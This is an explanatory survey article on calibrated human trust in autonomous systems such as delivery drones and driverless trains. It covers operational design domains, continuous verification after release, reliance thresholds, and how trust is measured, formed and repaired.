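# Calibrated trust and continuous verification of autonomous systems in open environments

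## Autonomous systems, open environments and who has to trust them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, uncrewed ships and software agents that operate computers for a user. Many of them work in open environments, meaning settings where nobody can list every possible situation before release, so their makers cannot test every case. Two lines of work address this problem. Psychologists and designers who study calibrated trust want people's trust in a system to match how well it performs. Engineers who work on continuous verification keep checking a system's behaviour after release, for as long as it stays in use.

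### What makes a system autonomous

Engineers don't agree on where to draw the line between automated and autonomous systems. Rouff and Watkins (2022), in *Assured Autonomy Survey*, describe automation as a fixed sequence of steps that replaces a routine manual process. An autonomous system governs itself and needs little or no further input to reach a goal that a human has given it. By these definitions, a simple cruise control that holds the speed the driver picks is automated, while a car that works out when to overtake is much closer to autonomous.

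Because the line is blurred, many writers use levels. Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale from 1978, which Rouff and Watkins reproduce, is still useful. At level 5 the system picks an action and carries it out if the operator approves. At level 6 it announces the action early enough for the operator to stop it. At level 7 it does the whole job and reports afterwards. Rouff and Watkins suggest that a system could be called autonomous from level 7. On the definition above, autonomy starts at level 6, where the system acts without approval unless the operator stops it. The difference between these two levels matters for trust because an operator at level 6 can still use what she knows about the system before it acts, while at level 7 she can use that knowledge only for later tasks.

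### Closed and open environments

A driverless metro train and a delivery drone both operate with nobody on board at the controls, but in very different surroundings. The metro runs on its own track, mostly in tunnels or behind barriers. *RailGoerl24* (2025), which presents a set of images for training person detectors on trains, notes that such metros are nicknamed "horizontal lifts" and need no cameras to look for people. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) says that most driverless trains of its day had almost no autonomy, because a train on such a track has so little to decide. This closed arrangement has worked for years, and by March 2018 there were 64 fully automated metro lines running in 42 cities, according to *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026).

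On a main line, the same train would run beside forest, cross roads and encounter people on unfenced stretches of track. Full automation is still not standard practice on main lines. An operator could in principle fence everything, but the cost would not be justifiable according to *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023). Whether an environment is open therefore depends partly on how much someone is willing to spend to close it.

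Delivery drones fly over cities in air that nobody can fence off. On 20 November 2026 an Amazon drone delivered shampoo to a back garden in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. As it took off again, it hit a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and came down on the neighbour's garage, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. It hurt no one. Any engineer could list overhead wires as a hazard, but no one could list every arrangement of wire, tree, shed and parcel in every garden that the service will reach. Amazon had said in August that it planned to serve nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year. More generally, *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) states that the complete set of situations an automated function must handle consists of all permutations of all conceivable interactions within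 its operating conditions.

### The operational design domain

Makers respond by declaring a system fit to operate only under certain conditions, which are called its operational design domain. The term comes from road vehicles. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025) records a 2021 definition that covers weather and other environmental conditions, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. A drone maker might specify daylight, wind below some speed, no ice, and a delivery spot clear of overhead wires.

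Such a boundary is harder to state precisely than the example suggests. ISO (2023), the international standards body, has published a hierarchy of conditions for this purpose, covering both static and dynamic attributes. But a UN working group that drew up rules for driverless vehicles left a common taxonomy for describing these domains to later work, according to a list of its planned activities on GlobalAutoRegs.

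Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that engineers mostly turn to machine learning where they cannot write a full specification of the task. The limits of a machine-learning component are therefore the hardest to state, even though they most need stating. The paper's example is software that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. Engineers can set limits on the aircraft's position and speed and on the weather, or on properties of the image itself, such as brightness and contrast. These two kinds of limit do not always match, so an approach in permitted weather can still produce an image unlike anything in the training data.

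A well-stated boundary is of little use if a system can cross it without detecting it. BSI (2023), the British standards body, uses a separate term, "target operational domain", for the area where a system will be deployed, and notes that this area may contain conditions outside the design domain. Fog can form on a road that was clear when the trip began, and the car then has to detect the fog with sensors that the fog is degrading. A drone can measure wind fairly directly, but its sensors may miss a thin cable against a grey sky, and it would then breach the condition "clear of overhead wires" without any sign that it had done so.

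The idea has begun to spread to software. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts it for agents that detect and contain attacks on computer networks, where a mistaken response can itself take down a critical service. The boundary covers the defensive actions that an agent has authority to take on its own, and it is defined by permissions instead of weather and road layout.

### Who has to trust the system

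*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) lists operators, regulators, developers, "unintended users" and, to some extent, the environment as stakeholders in an autonomous system. When considering trust, it helps to group people by what they can do when something goes wrong.

An operator supervises or uses the system and can override it, whether from on board, from a control room or at a keyboard. Her evidence comes from displays, alarms and her memory of how the system behaved on earlier runs. She has to decide repeatedly, sometimes within seconds, whether to let it carry on, check what it is doing or take over.

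Bystanders and passengers have no override. They can decide whether to board, order a delivery or step into the road in front of a driverless car, and they can complain afterwards. WOWO's *NTSB gathering information after Amazon delivery drone crashes onto Michigan garage* reports that residents near Amazon's drone sites have done so. They usually know less than the operator, but the Huntington Woods crash may have been an exception. Jim Brennan, whose wife had ordered the delivery, told a local television station that he realised the drone was under a wire and would come up beneath it. For a moment he may have had better evidence about that take-off than anyone else, but he had no way to use it. His neighbour, who had made no decision about the drone, ended up with a damaged roof.

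A regulator or buyer decides whether an autonomous system may operate, where, on what terms, and when to withdraw it. A fleet operator that buys driverless cars faces much the same choice as the authority that licenses them. Both need to judge how a whole fleet performs across the conditions it will meet, rather than a single take-off or lane change. They depend on test results, the maker's safety documents and incident records to do this.

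The division of labour between these parties can shift. Under American rules from 2016, a remote pilot generally had to keep a small commercial drone in sight, and flights beyond that range needed individual waivers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a replacement that would authorise whole organisations and make them responsible for safety management, maintenance and oversight, as National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* explains. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, days before its deadline. The change would shift much of the judgement from a pilot who watches one drone to an authority that assesses a company.

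### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

The rest of the subject depends on distinguishing trustworthiness, trust and reliance, which people conflate in everyday speech. A delivery drone's trustworthiness is how well it actually delivers parcels without hitting anything, at a given kind of address and in given weather. Trust is a person's expectation that it will do so. Reliance is how the person acts towards the drone, as when a remote supervisor leaves a take-off to it instead of ordering it to hold.

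Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each change without the others. A supervisor of forty drones may trust only some of them but rely on them all because she has no time to check the rest. A software update can make a drone less trustworthy while everyone's trust in it stays the same. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness for each task and condition.

The words "in given weather" matter because a system's measured reliability depends on the conditions in which it is tested. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that tells cats from dogs and correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who shows it 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an average accuracy of 94%, while one who reverses the numbers will measure 86%. In Germany, which has roughly three dogs for every four cats, the program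 would be right about 90.7% of the time. The program is the same in all three cases, and only the mix of animals differs. Similarly, a drone fleet's record over suburbs with buried cables may be a poor predictor of its performance on streets with overhead wires.

Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* that once a machine makes its own decisions, people need to know whether it makes them for the user's benefit, as well as how well it performs. They cite systems that covertly pollute more than the law allows, which may still do what their makers intended reliably enough. The point is fair, but purpose is harder to measure than performance, and most evidence on whether people trust machines to the right degree concerns how often the machines get a task right.

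### Checks before and after release

Verification means checking a system against a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Before release, engineers can prove properties of the software mathematically, run it in simulation, test it on a track and hold supervised trials. If they find a fault at this stage, they have to redesign the system. After release, they check the real system in its real surroundings. An onboard program can compare the system's actions with the specification as they happen, and a maker or regulator can collect incidents from the whole fleet over months.

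Older practice relied almost entirely on work done before release. Chance and colleagues observe that most existing standards run from requirements through design and testing to deployment, and that conventional methods assume the requirements can be written completely and precisely in advance. Open environments undermine that assumption, as do systems that keep learning in use. Some engineers therefore argue that proof at design time is unattainable for complex, highly automated systems, and that checks during operation must provide part of the assurance. Even with those checks, somebody must still decide what counts as correct behaviour in situations nobody foresaw.

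Regulation has moved in the same direction. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show before release that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They must then monitor and report on its performance on the road, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). When the drafts came before the forum in March, a co-chair of the working group said they relied less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring in service, and its safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use, according to a session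 report on GlobalAutoRegs.

Some of the evidence from checks after release comes from accidents that cause damage. The Huntington Woods crash gave Amazon evidence about take-offs under cables, and the company said that it investigates such events and uses the findings to improve the service. Betz (2026) reported in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* that the FAA opened its own investigation.

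### Why trust and verification need each other

Monitoring produces evidence of trustworthiness, but that evidence affects reliance only when it reaches people who can act on it. Suppose Amazon's records showed that drone take-offs near wires fail far more often than others. The company could change the software without anyone else adjusting their trust in the drone, but every other remedy depends on someone knowing about the problem. A remote supervisor could watch those take-offs more closely if her screen marked them. The FAA could restrict deliveries to addresses near wires if incident reports listed those failures separately, and a customer could choose a different spot in the garden if the app showed the reason. If the finding stayed in a company database, they would all keep relying on the drone as before.

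A display or a safety report, in turn, can be no better than the measurements behind it. After the crash, Amazon stated that its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day and that incidents are "extremely rare". The number of flights gives only the denominator of a failure rate. Without a count of incidents, a resident of Huntington Woods cannot tell whether "extremely rare" means one crash a year or one a week.

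## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

To find out whether a supervisor trusts a delivery drone too much, a researcher has to compare how often the supervisor expects the drone to succeed with the success rate in its flight log. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) is the usual starting point for defining trust. It defines trust as an attitude, specifically a person's expectation that an agent, whether a person or machine, will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose.

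Other writers had defined trust as a willingness to take a risk, or as the state of having taken one. Lee and See distinguished trust from both, using a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour such as reliance if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an autopilot and intend to use it, but fly by hand because she has no time to switch it on. Defining trust as use would wrongly classify her as distrustful.

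### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See judge a person's trust by its calibration, resolution and specificity. If a supervisor expects a drone to succeed in 96 of every 100 drops, and it does, her trust is well calibrated. She overtrusts the drone if she expects 99, and distrusts it if she expects 80.

Resolution is how precisely her trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose the drone's success rate ranges from 80% at the worst addresses to 99% at the best, while her expectations range only from 94% to 97%. She has ranked the addresses correctly, but large differences in performance produce only small differences in her trust.

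Specificity has two forms. Functional specificity means that a supervisor trusts the parts of the system separately, for instance the navigation more than the wire detection. Temporal specificity means that her trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, including those caused by the surroundings, such as fog. She can be perfectly calibrated on average without any temporal specificity. If a drone manages 99% on clear days, 81% on foggy ones and 96% over the year, a supervisor who always expects 96% is right on average but expects slightly too little on clear days and far too much on foggy ones.

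### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the information that supports trust into three kinds, a scheme they took from earlier work by Lee and Moray. Performance is what the system does, including its record so far. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

Process information can be useful before a system has a performance record. A supervisor who knows that her drone detects wires with a camera can lower her trust on the first foggy morning, while a colleague who has only the delivery statistics must wait for some deliveries to fail. Knowing the system's purpose helps in a similar way. Purpose overlaps with what engineers now document as the operational design domain, and an operator who knows that the designers didn't intend the drone to fly in icy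 weather can ground it without data on how it performs there.

Lee and See add that trust can be fragile when it rests on only one of these bases and stable when it rests on several. They cite studies of trust between people, so applying this claim to machines is a reasonable guess rather than a finding.

### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the two ways reliance goes wrong their standard names. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor a system badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. They also called it "abuse" when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it.

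Lee and See give examples of both failures. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators at some paper mills made the opposite mistake, rejecting automated controllers and undermining their potential benefits.

Disuse often begins with false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley explain that designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose one flight in a thousand has a failing motor, and an alarm catches 99% of failing motors but also sounds on 5% of healthy flights. In a thousand flights, it will sound about 51 times, and only about one of those alarms will be real. A supervisor who learns to ignore this alarm is responding sensibly to her experience, but she will probably ignore the real warning too.

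### Trust for the right reason

Trust can match a system's performance by luck. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their example is a user who trusts a program because of its high-quality interface. Well-funded teams tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so her trust may often be about right. But if the model got worse while the interface stayed the same, her trust would not change.

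To test how much of a person's trust is warranted under this definition, a researcher measures the trust, changes how well the system actually performs, and measures the trust again. The researcher might handicap the system or replace it with one that is never wrong. A larger change in trust means that more of the original trust was warranted.

It is better to distinguish "warranted" from "calibrated" trust, though some writers treat the terms as synonyms. Appropriate trust need not be warranted, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023). Trust can also be warranted but badly calibrated, as when an operator's trust rises and falls with performance but is always ten points too high. The causal requirement for warranted trust is especially important for systems that change after release, because trust that matches performance by coincidence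 in March should not be expected to match after a software update in April.

The test would be most informative when users face real risk, but that is also when it is hard to run. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues hold that trust exists only where the user risks something, so asking people whether they trust a system with a trivial task does not measure trust. But researchers cannot responsibly degrade a drone in secret while it flies over people's gardens, so they have to use simulators, where participants lose little or nothing in a crash. They cannot be sure that people would show the same trust in real danger.

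### When an operator should rely on a system

How much trust an operator needs before she relies on a system depends on what she stands to gain and lose. Suppose that a remote supervisor can either leave a drop to the drone or fly it by hand through a camera. Let b be what she gains, compared with flying by hand, when the drone gets the drop right, and let c be what she loses when the drone gets it wrong. If the drone succeeds with probability p, leaving the drop to it is worth on average

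pb − (1 − p)c.

Flying by hand is worth zero on this scale. She should therefore rely on the drone when the expression is greater than zero, which rearranges to

p > c/(b + c).

If an error costs as much as a success gains, the threshold is 50%. It rises towards 100% as errors become more expensive.

In an invented example, a successful automatic drop saves the supervisor one minute, and a failed one takes her twenty minutes to sort out. With b = 1 and c = 20, the threshold is 20/21, or 95.2%. The drone succeeds on 99% of drops in clear weather and 81% in fog, and one delivery in six is in fog. Its overall success rate is 96%, just above the threshold, so a supervisor who knows only the average will always rely on it, while one who knows the figure for fog will fly the drops in fog herself.

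In 600 deliveries, 100 of them in fog, the drone would fail five times in clear weather and 19 times in fog. If she relies on it throughout, she saves 576 minutes and loses 480, a net gain of 96 minutes. If she relies on it only in clear weather, she saves 495 minutes and loses 100, a net gain of 395. Her estimate of the drone's average reliability can be exactly right in both cases, and the extra 299 minutes come entirely from temporal specificity.

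The threshold also depends on how long the drop would take by hand. Fog makes hand-flying harder too, and if it adds four minutes to a drop by hand, a successful automatic drop saves her five minutes and a failed one takes only 16 minutes longer than flying by hand. The threshold falls to 16/21, or 76.2%, and the drone becomes the better choice with the same 81% success rate. To decide whether to rely on a machine, an operator therefore has to know both how well it performs and how well she would do without it.

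### The case for calibrating trust

The argument that operators ought to have calibrated trust rests on four premises:

1. For a given task and condition, a system has a definite level of trustworthiness.
2. Its operator can learn that level.
3. Her trust guides whether she relies on the system.
4. Outcomes improve when she relies on it in the right cases.

**A definite level.** The invented drone's 81% success rate in fog is an average over many different conditions. The drone might succeed 97% of the time in thin fog and 65% in thick fog, with the two equally common. Thick fog could be split again by the time of day or the number of trees, until each category contained a single flight that either succeeded or failed. But the operator needs to split a category only when the parts fall on different sides of her threshold. With a threshold of 95.2%, separating thin fog from thick changes what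 she should do. If the drone succeeded 85% of the time in thin fog and 77% in thick, the split would make no difference, because both rates are below the threshold.

*Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration for a particular user, system and scenario. It calls trust in a system calibrated only if that trust is calibrated for all users and all scenarios. This standard is harder to apply in open environments, because nobody could confirm that it had been met without being able to list the scenarios.

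Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that people often apply the idea of calibration where it does not fit. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in foggy terrain with a storm coming, and an AI tool correctly tells him that the left path is shorter. He takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures his head. The tool's accuracy about the distance doesn't settle whether he made a good decision. Calibration, they argue, assumes that there is a way to judge whether an output is correct, a stable standard to judge it by, and a fixed set of goals and options. They accept that it works for well-defined problems, where these exist.

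Many tasks for autonomous systems are better defined than the hiker's problem. A parcel either lands undamaged in the right garden or it doesn't, and the supervisor's goals do not change halfway through the drop. In an open environment, however, the probability of success is often unknown because the log contains no flights under similar conditions. The supervisor can still use the threshold, because she needs only good grounds to believe that the probability is above 95.2%. If she has none, she should fly the drop herself. Under this policy, she will sometimes fly drops that the drone could have handled. The policy also works only if she or the drone detects that the conditions are unfamiliar. Benk and Sokol's objection is stronger for software agents with broad and shifting goals, because the user may not know in advance what would count as success.

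People can think a system's accuracy is changing when it is constant. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, ran three experiments with systems whose accuracy stayed constant. Participants thought the system became less accurate over time when it detected objects in photographs, but more accurate when it sorted texts by topic. In the photograph experiment, participants who corrected the system's bounding boxes rated it less accurate than did participants who only marked its answers right or wrong.

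Those participants reviewed the system's output item by item, which gave them more information than many operators get. The drone supervisor has less information. After 60 deliveries she will have seen about ten in fog. The drone fails in fog nearly one time in five, but the chance that all ten deliveries succeeded is still 0.81^10, or about 12%, so roughly one supervisor in eight would never have seen a failure in fog. The premise is more plausible if someone gives her the fleet's records, broken down by weather.

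**From trust to reliance.** Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Parasuraman and Riley write that trust, mental workload and risk all influence whether people use automation, and that use is hard to predict because these factors interact and individuals differ greatly.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured the connection between people's trust in an AI assistant and their acceptance of its advice. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated assistant's advice, gave a final answer, learned which answer was correct, and then rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Some participants were doctors making diagnoses. In cases where these doctors had at first disagreed with the assistant, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower,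 and rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

These are correlations, because the researchers measured the doctors' trust but did not manipulate it. A doctor who found a run of cases difficult might both trust the assistant more and defer to it more often. The differences are large and in the expected direction, but they leave room for other influences, since doctors with high trust still rejected about three in four wrong diagnoses. The premise therefore holds as a tendency. Better-calibrated trust will change little for the supervisor of forty drones, who has no time to check most of them, until she has fewer to supervise.

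**Better outcomes.** The threshold rule supports this premise, provided that b and c include everyone's gains and losses. The supervisor's figures covered only her own time. If a failed drop can also damage a neighbour's roof, the total loss might be equivalent to 200 minutes instead of twenty, and the threshold would rise to 200/201, or 99.5%. She should then fly every drop herself, even in clear weather. A supervisor with perfectly calibrated trust can still rely on a drone too much from the neighbour's point of view, because the neighbour bears most of the loss.

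### Whether people can trust a machine at all

Some philosophers think that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust exposes us to betrayal, while mere reliance exposes us only to disappointment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains. A broken alarm clock may disappoint its owner, but it has not betrayed her. For Baier, the difference is that we count on people's goodwill when we trust them. For Katherine Hawley, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and will do it. A drone has no goodwill or commitments of its own.

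*In AI We Trust*, by the philosopher Mark Ryan (2020), applies this reasoning to AI. Ryan finds that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe in its competence and be vulnerable to what it does, but that it has no motives towards them and cannot betray them. It therefore satisfies only what he calls the rational account of trust, which treats trust as a kind of prediction, and he regards this as merely reliance. Mark Coeckelbergh had suggested that people may have "quasi-trust" in artefacts that seem to them something like social beings. Ryan replies that such trust is misplaced, deceives people about what AI can do, and obscures the responsibility of the companies behind it.

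Onora O'Neill's view is closer to calibration. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'*, she rejects the aim of increasing trust and recommends "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". To place trust well, people need a sense of others' competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matters, according to REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her work for the British assessment of university research. A drone can be competent and reliable, but honesty is a quality of the people who publish its crash figures.

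The philosophical accounts also have problems. O'Neill and others object to Baier's account on the grounds that we often trust strangers without assuming they bear us goodwill. Andrew Kirton challenges Hawley's account with the example of an enlisted sailor who, after his ship sank, trusted his rescuers to ignore their commitment to save the officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. He felt betrayed when the rescuers kept that commitment. If the example works, people sometimes trust others to break a commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes "risk-assessment" views, on which trusting someone is simply judging the risk of relying on them to be low. These views apply easily to machines, though critics complain that they erase the distinction between trust and reliance. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial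 Intelligence*, found it "somewhat disheartening" that the argument was still going on at the end of 2025.

Most of the case for calibration holds whichever side is right. An engineer can replace "trust" with "expected reliability" in all four premises without changing the threshold. Ryan's serious worry about responsibility remains. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues partly address it by describing trust in AI as the belief that a system will uphold a particular contract. They chose the term "contract" because it implies an obligation on the developer. Hawley's account supports a similar conclusion, since she holds that commitments can come from roles. People can expect a drone to clear a wire and trust its maker to report honestly how often it fails to. These two attitudes need different evidence, and a person can reasonably hold one without the other.

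### Asking people how much they trust a system

Most questionnaires do not separate these attitudes cleanly. According to Srinivasan and Thomason, the Trust in Automation questionnaire covers six aspects: reliability and competence, predictability, familiarity, the developers' intentions, the person's general readiness to trust, and overall trust in automation. A high total could come from a good opinion of the machine or of the company that made it. Reporting the parts separately helps, as does asking a narrower question. Srinivasan and Thomason used a single rating of how much the person trusted the assistant to help with the task, which is quick enough to repeat after every problem.

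Neither kind of rating can show by itself whether trust is calibrated. A score of 7 out of 10 does not correspond to any particular success rate, so nobody can tell whether it is too high for a drone that succeeds 96% of the time. A researcher can instead ask for an estimate on the same scale as the machine's record, such as how many of the next hundred drops in fog will succeed, and compare the answer with the true figure of 81. Asking about fog and clear weather separately also measures specificity, which a single question about the drone in general would miss. The test for warranted trust does not need a shared scale, because it depends only on whether a rating changes when performance does.

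### Counting what people accept

Researchers can also observe reliance directly. The simplest measure is the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which a person switches to the system's answer. A high switch rate can reflect either good judgement or obedience, since someone who always gives way scores 100%. Researchers therefore split the cases by whether the advice was right. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that a person accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that she rejects.

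Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, turns these two rates into a measure of discrimination and a measure of leaning. It assumes that each piece of advice gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. Right advice tends to make a better impression than wrong advice, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and each follows a bell curve of the same width. She accepts whatever makes an impression above some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Bias, usually written c (a different c from the cost of an error), is the position of her cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. If H is the hit rate and F is the share of wrong advice that she accepts, then

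d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A negative c means that she leans towards accepting.

In another invented example, a new display raises an operator's hit rate from 80% to 92%, while her correct rejection rate stays at 60%, so F stays at 40%. She catches no more of the system's errors than before, and her bias moves from −0.29 to −0.58, which means she leans further towards agreeing with the system. Her d′ still rises from about 1.1 to about 1.66, which on its own would look like a clear success.

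The rise in d′ still reflects better judgement. If the display had only made her more willing to accept advice, without helping her tell right advice from wrong, a hit rate of 92% would have meant accepting about 62% of the wrong advice. Her better judgement led her to accept more good advice, but not to reject more wrong advice. With the same new sensitivity, she could have kept her hit rate at 80% and rejected 79% of the wrong advice.

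Which result is better depends on how much the operator gains by accepting right advice and loses by accepting wrong advice. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pieces of advice are right and, as before, accepting right advice gains 1 and accepting wrong advice loses 20. Before the display, the operator gains 720 and loses 800, so she would have done better to ignore the system. Afterwards she gains 828 and still loses 800, for a net gain of 28. If she had used the improvement to reject more wrong advice instead, her net gain would have been about 300. This difference isn't visible from d′ alone, so studies should always report the hit and correct rejection rates with it.

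Even the two rates can mislead, because they depend on how each acceptance turned out. The supervisor who relies on the drone only in clear weather still sees five failures in 500 drops. All five count as over-reliance, although she was right to rely on the drone given what she knew. A low correct rejection rate may therefore mean that the operator was careless or that nothing on her screen distinguished the bad cases from the good ones.

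Another pair of measures tracks whether a person changed her answer after seeing the system's advice. Among cases where her first answer was wrong and the system's was right, relative positive AI reliance is the share in which she switched to the system's answer. Among cases where her first answer was right and the system's was wrong, relative positive self-reliance is the share in which she kept her own.

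The results can differ sharply from hit rates. For example, an operator might receive 100 pieces of correct advice on questions with two possible answers. She initially answers 70 correctly and keeps those answers, then switches to the right answer on nine of the other 30. Her hit rate is 79%, but her relative AI reliance is only 30%, because most of her hits came from questions on which she and the system already agreed. She might also receive 40 pieces of wrong advice. She initially answers 25 of these questions correctly and keeps 15 of those answers, so her self-reliance is 60%. On the other 15 questions, she and the system initially made the same mistake. These shared errors lower her correct rejection rate to 37.5% but are excluded from her self-reliance.

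These measures require people to give an answer before they see the system's advice. This suits diagnosis better than driving, where a safety driver doesn't record what she would do before the car acts. When a system acts first, researchers can usually observe only whether the operator intervened, and must judge separately whether she should have. Asking for a first answer may also make people think harder than they would at work, so laboratory results could overstate how well people resist bad advice.

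### When stated trust and observed reliance differ

Because trust is only one influence on behaviour, neither kind of measure can replace the other. An observer who inferred trust from behaviour would conclude that the supervisor of forty drones was complacent, and might recommend warning her about limits she already knows. Conversely, Lee and See note that operators who trust a system may leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

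General questionnaires about attitudes can even predict the opposite of what people do. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a scale of complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. This may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, though Lee and See say this explanation needs more research.

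The doctors' results suggest that ratings of a particular system, taken during use, follow behaviour more closely, but researchers cannot easily infer the ratings from the behaviour. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several rules of thumb and trained models, using only what could be observed in each interaction. None of these methods accurately predicted when a person's trust was especially high or low. For now, a system that adjusted its warnings to its operator's trust would have to interrupt her work to ask how much she trusted it.

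## How trust forms, grows and breaks with use

A new supervisor has some trust in her delivery drone before she has seen it fly. Part of it comes from her disposition, since some people trust machines more readily than others, and part from her situation. She learns the rest from experience. Hoff and Bashir called these dispositional, situational and learned trust in 2015, according to Kalluri's *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026).

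A simple model of how disposition and learning might combine treats a supervisor's disposition as a memory of ten earlier deliveries. A trusting supervisor starts as though nine of them had succeeded and a sceptical one as though five had, so they expect success rates of 90% and 50%. Each then adds the deliveries she observes to the count. After 100 real deliveries, 96 of them successful, the trusting supervisor expects a success rate of 105/110, or 95.5%, and the sceptic expects 101/110, or 91.8%. The gap between their expectations has shrunk from 40 percentage points to less than four.

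Research suggests that trust in automation depends more on the machine than on the person's disposition. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer et al., 2016) pooled the experiments available at the time. Across 164 comparisons between conditions from 30 studies, the average difference in trust was 0.48 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Features of the automation and features of the person made nearly equal differences, 0.53 and 0.49. The gap was much wider in a second set of 63 correlations from 16 studies, where trust correlated at 0.41 with the automation's features and only 0.16 with the person's. Squaring these correlations shows that the automation's features account for about 17% of the variation in trust and the person's for under 3%.

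The correlations are probably the better guide to what matters most, because the size of a difference between conditions depends on how extreme the experimenters made those conditions. Schaefer and colleagues had too few results to estimate the effect of the environment, which is a serious gap for understanding trust in systems such as drones that fly in fog.

A later meta-analysis of trust in robots (Hancock and colleagues, 2021) found a similar ranking. According to Kalluri, trust correlated at 0.60 with the robot's performance and at 0.22 with personal characteristics such as a general readiness to trust. Kalluri gives two different counts of the studies behind these figures, so they should be read with some caution.

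### Failure and repair

Early failures lower trust more than later ones, even for someone who gives every flight equal weight. If the trusting supervisor's first delivery fails, her estimate drops from 90% to 9/11, or 81.8%. The same failure after 100 deliveries would lower it by less than one point.

An early failure can also keep people from seeing the evidence that would correct their distrust. A supervisor whose first flights with a drone go unusually well will keep using it, and its later failures will lower her estimate of its reliability. If the first flights go badly, she may return to flying by hand and then see no successes that would raise her estimate. Early bad luck is therefore more likely than early good luck to leave someone with the wrong level of trust permanently.

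People also seem to give failures extra weight. According to Kalluri, Hancock and colleagues found that a failure lowers trust about one and a half times as much as a success raises it. If the supervisor counts every failure as one and a half failures, in the long run she will expect a drone that succeeds 96% of the time to succeed only 94.1% of the time. In the earlier example, she needed at least 95.2% before leaving a drop to the drone, so this small error would make her stop using a drone that was just good enough.

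Despite this extra weight, trust need not decline over time, because a reliable machine succeeds far more often than it fails. Kalluri built the asymmetry into a computer simulation of human-robot teams, and total losses of trust were still only 0.07 to 0.55 times as large as total gains. The simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions, and some of its results are odd. For example, trust ended highest in a scenario where the team succeeded at only a third of its tasks. Kalluri treats this as miscalibrated trust, but it may also mean that the simulated people forgive too easily.

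Designers have tried to repair trust by having robots apologise, deny fault, explain themselves or promise to do better, with mixed results. According to Kalluri's summary, Esterwood and Robert found in 2023 that none of these fully restored people's view of a robot after three failures. Apologies worked better on people who thought the robot capable of emotion, and explanations on people who thought it had intentions. Timing may matter too, since Tower and Brooks reported in 2024 that admitting a failure unprompted preserved 41% more trust than explaining it afterwards.

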